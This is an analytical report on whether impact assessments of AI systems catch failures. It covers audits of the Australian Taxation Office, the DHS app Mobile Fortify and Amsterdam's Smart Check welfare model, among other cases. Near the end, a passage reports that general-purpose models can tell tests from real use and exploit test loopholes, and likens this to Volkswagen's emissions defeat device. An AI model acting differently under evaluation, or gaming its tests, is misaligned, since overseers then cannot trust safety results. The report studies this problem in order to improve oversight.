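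Of the 14 models that the ATO deployed between July 2023 and May 2024, 10 had an assessment, but apparently none of the 8 introduced in the previous 18 months did. Two documents together covered all 11 assessed models, so at least one must have covered six or more. The improvement could therefore reflect one diligent project team.

The audit also gives an example of an assessment completed after launch. The ATO uses a group of models to predict which taxpayers have wrongly claimed work-related expenses, and the first of these went live in about August 2021. Staff had drafted a short privacy check that April, but the project's sponsor had not approved it. The ATO completed an approved version on 1 July 2022, about 11 months after launch. It concluded that the project didn't need a full privacy assessment because it involved business-as-usual processes, but that reason would apply to almost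 any system that had been in use for that long.

The data ethics assessment for the same models came in December 2024, more than three years after launch and during the audit. In December 2023 and again in February 2024, the ATO's ethics team had asked the data scientists for an update on a related assessment. It got no reply, although both teams belonged to the same part of the ATO.

There is even less evidence that assessments affected what the ATO did. The auditors found no evidence that it had assessed bias and fairness while developing any of the 14 recent models, even though 10 had a data ethics assessment. They also found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14. The ATO's process did not require performance criteria before deployment, so the ATO had no agreed result that would lead it to withdraw a model.

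Staff may have carried out checks even where records are missing. In six of the 14 cases, emails showed that colleagues had reviewed or tested data and models. The models may also have worked well. In design tests, one of the expenses models was 19 percentage points better than the method it replaced at selecting taxpayers with wrong claims. But the ATO's later monitoring did not report results against the old baseline, so readers can't tell whether the gain lasted.

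ATO officers signed quality checklists stating that all 33 design documents for the 14 models had been "reviewed and accepted" before deployment. When the auditors looked at the documents, they found approval for 18 and no evidence of it for the other 15. The ATO explained that it finalises these documents when it delivers a model and may record updates elsewhere, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, anyone judging the files from the checklists alone would have counted 33 approvals.

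The ATO (2025) agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations, which include completing the missing assessments and checking in future that staff do them. It also said that a human always makes any decision that adversely affects a taxpayer. The ATO aimed to have an AI policy and risk guidance by December 2025, and to monitor its models across the organisation by December 2026. Whether a later audit can match an assessment to each model will be a better test than the ATO's agreement.

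### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration agents use to identify people in the street. An agent photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the images to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). These systems return possible matches with names and other details. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the app since 20 May 2025.

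In DHS's *Mobile Fortify* inventory entry of January 2026, ICE listed the app as high-impact and deployed, but listed every safeguard as in progress: testing before deployment, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, a fail-safe, an appeal process and user feedback. ICE had not yet identified the app's potential impacts because it planned to do so during the impact assessment. By then agents had been using the app for eight months. Officials have said agents used it more than 100,000 times, according to MEAWW's *ICE turns to Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition tech*.

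CBP had its own entry for the app, also marked high-impact. WIRED reported at the time that CBP described its monitoring protocols as sufficient, while ICE was still developing its own. ICE wrote in its entry that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models and referred readers to CBP, which owns and operates them. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* notes that the same systems check travellers at ports of entry, and that no single entry describes how the parts work together.

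An agency can reasonably rely on another agency's tests of a shared model. But CBP's results for travellers at a border post wouldn't show how often the app suggests the wrong person when an agent takes a quick photograph at the roadside, or what happens to that person next. ICE needed to examine both in its own assessment, because they depend on how it uses the app.

ICE did some paperwork early. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which collects immigration policy documents, lists a privacy threshold analysis from February 2025, three months before launch. This is a short form for deciding whether a project needs a fuller assessment. That November, a coalition of campaigners objected in a letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025) that nobody had done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app.

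ICE may not have broken the rules, despite what the January entry suggests, because M-25-21's deadline for documenting safeguards was not until 3 April 2026. But ICE had already lost the main benefit of assessing first, which is the chance to change or drop the app before agents use it on anyone.

After 3 April, agencies had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. DHS dated its next inventory update 12 June and posted it in July. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the app was still deployed and that ICE now answered the monitoring question with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." ICE gave no monitoring results or error rate. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked in FedScoop what had happened between April and July to the high-impact uses that had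 previously lacked information about safeguards. ICE's answer does not show when it finished the work. If it finished in March, it met the deadline, but if it finished in June, it should have suspended the app for two months.

DHS has defended Mobile Fortify as a lawful tool that speeds up arrests and reduces mistaken detentions of people with legal status. That benefit would be important if real, and the department could support the claim by publishing how many matches agents later found to be wrong, before and after the app was introduced. Even a finished impact assessment might not contain the most relevant figures. EconoTimes notes that M-25-21 does not repeat the 2024 memo's explicit requirement that agencies check for differences in performance between demographic groups.

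In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the current administration's minimal transparency standards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. These judgements are partly compatible, since answers like the "in progress" that ICE entered eight times can fill every required field but still leave a reader unable to judge the risk.

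DHS may have to complete fewer assessments in future. A policy it updated that month allows its chief AI officer to waive any of the policy's requirements, including its prohibitions on particular uses, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) discusses tools that need no waiver because DHS has classed them below the high-impact tier, including a network of border surveillance towers whose alerts help determine where armed agents go. Outsiders who count only overdue assessments will miss those that DHS waived or decided weren't required.

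### The department's own compliance figures

Mobile Fortify is one app, and critics chose it because it was alarming. More broadly, DHS (2024) stated in December 2024 that 24 of its 29 deployed safety- or rights-impacting uses (83%) met the minimum practices under the previous administration's rules. That is far better than the ATO's record.

But the department's inspector general reported in 2025 that DHS had limited evidence that its AI use complied with federal requirements. The audit, quoted by Biometric Update, explained that DHS had no formal process to identify, review and validate the data in its mandatory AI reports. According to EconoTimes, the inspector general also found 66 AI uses that DHS had listed internally but left out of its public reporting without formal justification.

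Omissions of that size can change a compliance rate considerably. If, for illustration, 10 of the 66 omitted uses were deployed, belonged in the higher tier and did not meet the practices, the rate would fall from 24 in 29 (83%) to 24 in 39 (62%). Nobody outside the department can tell what the actual number is.

The list was also out of date in places. In January, ICE listed a high-impact translation tool, used in immigration interviews, as not yet deployed. In the mid-2026 update, it reported that the tool had been running since June 2025.

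### Audits in other countries

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by public bodies and found that only three met all of its basic requirements. The sample was small and not random, but the auditors inspected each algorithm. In 2024 the court asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and received details of 433 systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% appeared in the public algorithm register. These answers came from a questionnaire, so they are less reliable than the inspections, although organisations have little reason to say falsely that they had not done an assessment.

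Outsiders can partly check compliance in Canada, because departments must publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments. In 2024 the research project Tracking Automated Government listed 303 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used or tried. The federal government had published fewer than 30 assessments. In November 2025 it launched an AI register listing more than 400 systems.

Dividing one number by the other wouldn't give a compliance rate, because the Canadian directive doesn't apply to every tool on these lists. A tool that transcribes meetings belongs in a register but doesn't need an assessment. A city police force's software and federal systems from before April 2020 don't need one either. Measuring compliance would require identifying which register entries the directive covers and looking for each one's assessment, which is essentially what the Australian auditors did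 with the ATO's 43 models. The published Canadian files can show that an assessment exists, but a reader also needs the system's launch date to know whether the assessment came before the launch.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked a DHS cybersecurity tool against 11 accountability practices. The tool detects personal information so that staff don't share it unnecessarily. DHS had fully implemented four of the practices, partly implemented five, and not implemented the other two, which were documenting where the tool's data came from and assessing whether those data were reliable.

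GAO made eight recommendations and has since closed all eight as implemented, describing what DHS did for each and the documents that support it. By January 2025, less than a year after the audit, DHS had begun tracking the rate of false detections, written a monitoring plan and assessed the data. These changes are substantial, but they concern a single tool, and DHS assessed the data only after it had started using the tool, when it should have done so before.

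### Why assessments go missing

When organisations don't carry out the assessments they require, officials and commentators usually blame a shortage of skilled staff, unclear ownership, rules introduced after the system, or the lack of any penalty. The audits support some of these explanations better than others.

Staff shortages are a plausible reason for skipped assessments, but this is hard to confirm. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 12 experts named missing skills and technology among the obstacles to protecting privacy in federal AI, but the panel did not study why particular agencies had skipped an assessment. At the ATO, someone in the ethics team had time to follow up twice about the expenses models. The data scientists may have been too busy to answer, but the auditors' account doesn't establish that.

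The timing of the rules explains part of the Australian result. Some of the expenses models predate the ATO's requirement, and the ATO did not consider 18 of the 32 unassessed models new or significantly changed. Timing does not explain why the 12 models that came after the rule had no assessment. It also does not explain the Mobile Fortify case, because OMB issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, almost seven weeks before ICE began using the app, and the memo that M-25-21 replaced already had similar safeguards.

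Unclear ownership is the best-supported explanation for missed assessments. ANAO found that the ATO had not always defined who was responsible for AI across the organisation or for individual models. The ethics team kept a register of assessments staff had started or finished, but nobody compared it with the list of models that needed one, although this would have taken an afternoon. With Mobile Fortify, ICE could say that CBP was responsible for the models, and CBP had no control over what ICE agents did with a match.

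The lack of a penalty probably matters too, although the evidence is indirect. Under ATO guidance, staff on some projects should finish the ethics assessment before deployment, but the auditors describe nothing that stopped a model from going live without one. M-25-21 does set a consequence for noncompliance, and agencies responded to it. DHS had filled in most of its missing safeguard information by the summer of 2026. It also retired some high-impact tools and reclassified others around the same time, so the threat may have both improved compliance and reduced the number of systems that had to comply. Separating the two effects would require the department's internal records.

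These causes also call for different remedies. An organisation that hires more ethics specialists will gain little if project teams can ignore them. A cheaper fix is to make the release system block any model without an approved assessment number, which settles who must act and what happens if they don't. A team could still enter the number of an empty form, so someone has to read a sample of the submitted assessments.

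### What an outsider should ask for

A journalist, auditor or trade union trying to judge an organisation's practice will usually receive a policy and a completed template, which show little about what staff do. The table lists more useful requests, each with a warning sign from the cases above.

| Request | What it can reveal | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A complete inventory, with launch dates | Which systems should have an assessment | DHS kept 66 uses on an internal list and out of its public reporting |
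| Every dated version of the assessment | Whether staff finished it before launch and updated it later | The ATO approved a privacy check 11 months after launch |
| The documents behind a sample of sign-offs | Whether anyone reviewed what they signed | Checklists recorded 33 reviewed documents, 15 of which had no evidence of approval |
| Changes that the assessment caused | Whether the team acted on it | ATO models had an ethics assessment but no evidence of work on bias during development |
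| Projects that reviewers rejected or stopped, with reasons | Whether a bad result has consequences | ICE retired a tool that scored immigrants' likelihood of absconding, seven years after deploying it, and the public record gives no clear reason |
| Waivers, exemptions and lowered tiers | Which systems escaped the requirement | DHS's chief AI officer can waive any part of its AI policy |

The inventory comes first because every percentage depends on it. An outsider can check it against records kept for other reasons, such as software invoices, staff account lists and data access requests. If the invented employer's finance department pays for 14 AI products and its inventory lists 9, the 5 missing products deserve more attention than the 9 files.

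With the inventory and the dates, an outsider can calculate separate rates for completion, timeliness and resulting changes. Suppose all 200 of the employer's uses need an assessment and 180 have one. The head of recruitment could truthfully report 90% compliance. If staff finished only 110 of the assessments before launch, 55% of uses had one in time to affect the decision. If 15 of those 110 led to a change in the tool, its instructions or its users' training, that is about one in seven.

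Nobody knows how often assessments should lead to changes in a project. A team that has learnt from earlier assessments will propose better projects, so reviewers will find less to change. Setting a target would also be unwise, because staff could meet it by leaving an easy mistake in every draft for the reviewer to catch. It is better to ask reviewers for two or three changes they are proud of, then compare the versions from before and after. Reviewers who have handled 180 assessments and can't name one change have probably filed them without scrutinising them.

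## Whether the assessments catch failures

An organisation can finish every assessment on time and still launch a harmful tool. To learn whether assessments catch failures, a researcher needs to know what faults a system had, whether the assessment found them before they hurt anyone, and whether someone then fixed or stopped the system.

Assessments that catch failures leave little public evidence. Suppose the invented employer's paired tests reveal that the hiring tool marks down applicants with career breaks, and the team rewrites the tool's instructions before launch. No applicant loses an interview to the fault, so no journalist reports it and no incident database records it. From outside, this employer looks the same as one whose tool never had the fault. Incident databases contain only the cases where something went wrong, so nobody can use them to count the failures that assessments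 prevented.

Comparing organisations that assess their tools with organisations that don't is also unreliable. An employer that takes assessment seriously probably has better testers, chooses better suppliers and avoids the riskiest uses, so its tools might fail less often even without the assessments. But an employer that runs monthly tests and invites complaints will also record problems that a careless employer never notices, which can make the careful employer's tool look worse.

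Following one system from proposal to outcome avoids some of these difficulties, and the best-documented example is a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Over six years, the Dutch national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system, partly because of an algorithm, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, its algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, in 2019 and wanted to show that a city could detect fraud fairly. It later gave its code, documents and several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint story appears as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the statistical analysis is in Lighthouse Reports'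 *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether to pass the application to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to make the first selection with less bias than its caseworkers, so that investigators would look into fewer people but find real problems more often. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

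The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any mistakes that staff had made more often about one group. The city admitted that the labels involved subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age.

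City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it.

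To test the model for bias, the city had to choose a definition of fairness. The table gives four measures for the original model, using Lighthouse Reports' figures.

| Measure | Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of those flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
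| False positive share | What share of the whole group does the model wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of the people whose applications need no investigation, what share does the model flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the false discovery rate. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

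That choice can widen the gap in false discovery rates. The false positive share equals the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate; for Dutch applicants, 34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%. Suppose the city reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7% but still flagged 53.0% of them. Only 25.8% of those flags would then be wrong, compared with 39.6% for Dutch applicants. The gap would grow from 6 percentage points to 14, so the reliability of a flag would depend more on the applicant's nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap grew when the city corrected the model.

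In the first serious test, in May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from the previous eleven months. Staff re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and men 14% more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

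The team then reweighted the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases not worth investigating. Afterward, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city went ahead with a live pilot.

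### The pilot and the decision to stop

The 2023 pilot began in April according to the city's documents, and in June according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and people it flagged could now face a real investigation.

According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than the old process, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was barely better at finding applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants.

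The city's account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. The city reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance can't both be right if they use the same measure and baseline. The journalists published more detailed figures, but the city had to run the calculations because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, there were no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's.

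The sample size may explain why the city called the bias analysis inconclusive. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The ratio would be 1.22, but its 95% interval, by the method used earlier for the hiring tool, would run from 0.92 to 1.61, which is compatible with both equal treatment and a serious bias against women. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, the interval would run from 1.01 to 1.47. The actual rates would show which case is closer, but in both cases 1,600 applications were too few for a precise answer.

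In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The project team had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Groot Wassink was right to put the burden of proof on the model, because the people it affects can't opt out of applying for welfare. But he required certainty, which no sample could provide. If a maximum acceptable ratio and a sample size large enough to test it had been set before the pilot, the team would have known what it had to show.

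### What each checkpoint caught

| Checkpoint | What it caught | What it missed or could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by privacy bodies and Deloitte | Nothing that stopped the project | The bias that the first test revealed |
| Participation Council | Age and other variables that could discriminate; doubts about proportionality | It could advise the city to stop but could not make it do so |
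| Test on past applications | Too many wrong flags for men and for people with foreign nationalities | Bias against parents |
| Retest after reweighting | Whether the correction worked for nationality | The reversal in live use |
| Live pilot | More investigations than planned; wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals | Whether caseworkers would have done better on the same applications |

The test on past applications was the most useful assessment and the least harmful, since it revealed a large bias before the model affected anyone. The team then changed the model and began a live pilot. Neither the city nor the journalists describe a second silent run on new applications before the pilot. Such a run might have revealed the reversed bias without exposing welfare applicants to wrongful investigations.

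Some of the excess flags were also predictable. A model trained on data in which more than half the cases are suspicious will tend to flag too many people in a population where few are. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not have explained why the bias reversed.

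Lighthouse Reports found that the original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the reweighting widened the gap. The city missed this bias because, according to a spokesperson, its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. After the childcare benefits scandal, parents were an obvious group to include.

The Participation Council advised the city to stop 20 months before the alderman did, but one case can't show how well such groups predict failures, because a group that opposes a project from the start will look right whenever the project fails. The council's advice did lead to a better model, and its objection about proportionality did not depend on the pilot's results. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, predicted more specifically that correcting the bias by nationality could leave bias against smaller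 groups, such as women with a migration background. The published pilot results can't confirm this because they compare women with men and Dutch with non-Dutch applicants.

The checkpoints did stop a model that had not been shown to be fair or clearly useful, but it is less certain whether this made the process fairer for applicants. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision with biased results. To know whether stopping the model helped, the city would have needed to compare the size of the two biases on the same applications.

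### Reviews followed by a stopped project

Amsterdam's case has more data than any other. The next best evidence comes from projects that ended after a review, where at least the change is visible.

West Midlands Police in England has an independent ethics committee that examines its data projects. In November 2019 the committee considered Most Serious Violence, a model that a group of police forces was developing with the National Crime Agency. According to a briefing from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2019), the model would score everyone already known to the police on their risk of committing a first serious offence with a gun or knife. The briefing described the project as nearly ready for operational use.

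WIRED reported in August 2020 that the developers had found a coding error in the training data. They had claimed an accuracy of up to 75% on West Midlands data, but it fell below 20% after they corrected the error. The committee rejected the model, and the developers stopped work on it. The committee deserves credit for refusing a weak tool, but it was the developers who found the error. The case shows that an outside review can keep a project open to question long enough for a fault to surface, but not that the committee would have found the fault by itself.

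A more recent failure at the same force came from a tool that nobody had proposed as a project. Staff used Microsoft's Copilot assistant while gathering evidence for an intelligence report on fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The authorities then banned the fans from a match at Aston Villa in November 2025. The report cited an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. An ethics panel had questioned the force about its use of AI only weeks before, according to The JC. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable told MPs on 6 January 2026, "We do not use AI", then wrote to them that the false match had come from Copilot.

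The chief constable said he had only recently learned of this. A review panel can't assess a use that the organisation's leaders don't know about, even when it asks the right question. The West Midlands Police Ethics Panel's advice also does not bind the force. The panel describes it as something the police chief and the commissioner consider when making their own decisions.

In 2024 the data science team at Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system, described assessments of six AI tools proposed for use there. Each assessment combined an ethics review, a financial projection and a simulation of how much patients would benefit, given how many cases staff had time to act on. Two of the tools moved on to planning and implementation.

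The simulation is a good idea because it can reveal a failure that an accuracy test would miss. If a model correctly identifies 100 patients a week who need a call and nurses have time to call 20, the other 80 don't get one. But two out of six isn't a detection rate, because the other four tools may have stalled over cost or timing, and nobody knows how they would have performed. The institution was also describing its own process, as Duke Health was with the four technologies in its guide.

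### Reviews that found problems

Finding a problem is weaker evidence that an assessment works than stopping one, because the organisation may ignore the finding. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports on thirteen assessments that their organisation, Eticas, carried out with the German development agency GIZ between 2022 and 2026. The systems were in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and included a landslide warning system in Rwanda, a tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs in Uganda, and a chatbot that gives farming advice in Kenya and India.

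In these light-touch assessments, the project teams completed a survey and shared their documents, code, data and models. The assessors then looked for risks in five areas: fairness, privacy, reliability, governance and security. They discussed the risks with the team and local experts, and wrote a report with recommendations. For the coffee tool, they recommended balancing men and women better in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any public release. The farming chatbot's team had carefully checked its answers against sources but had no structured defence against people who try to manipulate the chatbot with hidden instructions.

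The assessors found material risks in all thirteen systems. This shows that a short review can produce useful advice in places with few auditors, particularly since most of the systems were at an early enough stage to change easily. The result does not show how accurate the method is. An assessor who finds something wrong with every system might be very thorough, or might raise the same concerns regardless of what is there. To tell the difference, the researchers would need an independent list of each system's faults and some systems without serious ones. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also give no figures for how many recommendations the teams adopted or what happened afterwards, and they were judging their own organisation's work.

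Fuller audits by the same organisation give stronger evidence that outsiders can find problems that a headline figure doesn't show. One examined a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk. Its developers reported a high area under the curve, 0.94. But the model was actually predicting which children would enter a programme that separated them from their families, and it missed about one in four of those who did.

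Another weakness is that more than nine in ten alerts would concern children who did not go on to enter the programme, though some of them may still have needed help. Separation happened to about 3 children in 1,000, and the system suggested alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. Among 1,000 children, it would therefore flag 50 and correctly identify about 2 of the 3 who were separated.

The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard can't say whether the government adopted any of the recommendations, and they assume that the system is still scoring children. The audit found serious failures, but there is no evidence that it prevented any harm.

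### Reviews that people found useful

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have built a prototype for outside assurance, a review of both how a team built a system and what the system does. The prototype includes a chart of who is responsible for each stage, interview questions for each role, a four-level rating scale and a report template. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues tried it on a private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people involved in the two projects, then asked six experts what they thought of the method.

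The interviews uncovered several problems. The company had started its project largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI. Its designers had not properly consulted the intended users, and one team member described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool had no way to find out how it affected the people in need.

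But the company had already abandoned its tool when the researchers arrived. Explaining a known failure is easier than predicting one, and people looking back on a failed project may remember its early warning signs as clearer than they seemed at the time. The researchers also rated the tool on a scale they had designed using interviews about it. They did not collect data on how either system performed, and they found the experts partly through their own contacts. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the research centre that funded the work.

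Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their evidence as exploratory. The evidence supports the claims that reviewers can use the method and that it raises relevant questions. They think a true test of effectiveness would assign the method at random and follow the systems over time. One expert doubted that any organisation would volunteer for outside assurance, which would make such a trial hard to run.

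Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has been in use for longer. Researchers who want a grant from the university's institute for human-centred AI must describe their project's possible harms and how they will reduce them, and a panel then responds. In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. The issues it raised most often were harms to minority groups, the involvement of a wider range of people, possible misuse, and who was represented in the data, according to *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021). Among survey respondents, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

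Michael Bernstein, one of the review's founders, had expected complaints about red tape and was surprised by the survey's result, as he explained in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. The survey suggests that the review was not a great burden, but it is weak evidence about whether the review prevented harm. A researcher might report an "influence" after adding one paragraph to a proposal, and people who need the same institute's money next year have a reason to answer favorably. The review also takes place long before anyone uses the research. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of running the review, which is long enough to go back to the early projects and check which of the panel's concerns came true.

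### The study of 480 incidents

The largest study starts with the failures instead. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) began with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to how organisations manage AI in use, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480. They used software to search the reports and the database's other fields for signs that the organisation had followed provisions of the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For example, they counted words such as "recall" or "suspension" as signs that someone had withdrawn the system.

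Of the 480 incidents, 77.1% showed no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a product's release, and 99.6% showed no evidence of a data protection impact assessment. Organisations discovered only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Of those 24, 87.5% at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring provision, compared with 5.3% of incidents that outsiders discovered.

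These percentages describe what incident reports mention. A journalist writing about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice has little reason to say whether the company completed a data protection assessment, so one may exist even if the report does not mention it. The 99.6% also appears to include all 480 incidents, although the researchers considered the GDPR applicable to only 219. A missing sign of monitoring does not mean that anyone broke the AI Act, because the Act's monitoring duties do not apply yet. Mumtaz and colleagues state that their coding does not replace a legal judgement, but they still use the term "non-compliant".

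The difference between 87.5% and 5.3% partly results from the method. The researchers decided whether an organisation had monitored its system by searching for monitoring keywords and checking how the incident came to light, so an incident that the organisation detected itself was more likely to count as monitored. They warn that 24 cases is a small number and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. They still suggest introducing monitoring first, which may be sensible, but this comparison adds little support for it.

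The main problem is that every system in the sample failed. A larger sample or better coding would not fix this. Suppose 100 of an organisation's 1,000 AI uses fail in a year, and 90 of those 100 had no assessment. Whether this is evidence for assessment depends on how many of all 1,000 uses were assessed. The table shows three invented possibilities.

| Uses with an assessment | Uses without one | Failure rate with an assessment | Failure rate without one |
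|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 10 of 500, or 2% | 90 of 500, or 18% |
| 100 | 900 | 10 of 100, or 10% | 90 of 900, or 10% |
| 50 | 950 | 10 of 50, or 20% | 90 of 950, or 9.5% |

The incident file is identical in all three rows, so it is consistent with assessment preventing most failures, making no difference, or going mainly to the riskiest uses, which fail more often anyway. A complete inventory of uses would provide the missing numbers, but a comparison of assessed and unassessed uses would still have to account for differences in risk.

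### Tests before launch and behaviour afterwards

Smart Check was a fairly simple model that gave the same score to the same application whether or not anyone was testing it. Newer models may not be so consistent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. General-purpose models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release.

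People have deliberately built products that behave differently when tested. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A language model may behave differently in a test even if nobody intended it to, which makes the difference harder to find.

The international report covers the most capable general-purpose models and risks such as cyberattacks, so it doesn't show how often assessments of hiring or welfare tools miss faults for this reason. But an employer's tool built on such a model could have the same problem. If the invented employer's paired CVs look artificial, the model might treat them more carefully than real ones. The testers can reduce this risk by copying real applications, replacing the personal details, making small changes, and submitting the copies through the normal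 system. They can also compare the results with those from the silent evaluation, in which every application is real. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the test.

### Studies that could settle the question

Researchers could test how well assessors find faults by planting known faults in some copies of AI systems and their project files, then giving all the copies to assessors who don't know which ones were altered. For a hiring tool, the faults might include an instruction that penalises career gaps, a summary that drops foreign qualifications, and a log that fails to record unopened applications. Some copies should have no planted fault, so researchers can also count false alarms. Comparing the results with those of a second group, who don't use the method under test, would show whether the method improves on ordinary professional judgement.

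Twenty faulty copies would give only a rough answer. If assessors found the fault in 15 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 89%. The researchers would also have to choose faults that resemble real ones, perhaps by taking them from past incidents. Such a study is cheap and harms nobody, but it can't show whether managers would act on a finding, or whether assessors would find a kind of fault that the researchers hadn't thought of.

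A government could measure how assessments affect real outcomes by introducing them in stages. Suppose 12 departments must adopt a new method, but there are only enough trained reviewers to add three departments each quarter. If the government draws lots for the order, the departments that start later serve as a comparison for those that start earlier, and the order doesn't depend on how careful each department is. No department loses an assessment because of the study, since the reviewers could not have covered every department at once.

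This study needs a large number of uses because serious failures are fairly rare. If p₁ is the failure rate without the assessment and p₂ the rate with it, a common approximation for the number of uses needed in each group is:

**n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The factor 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If assessment halved the failure rate from 10% to 5%, the study would need about 430 uses in each group. In practice it would need more, because uses in the same department share staff and suppliers and tend to succeed or fail together. The invented employer, with 200 uses, could not run this study alone. The US federal government has thousands of uses in its inventory, which is enough, at least if failures are as common as in this example.

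Someone outside the departments must count failures the same way in all of them. If each department reported its own failures, those using the new method might find more because they were looking harder. An outside team could examine a random sample of decisions from every department, including those that had not yet started using the method.

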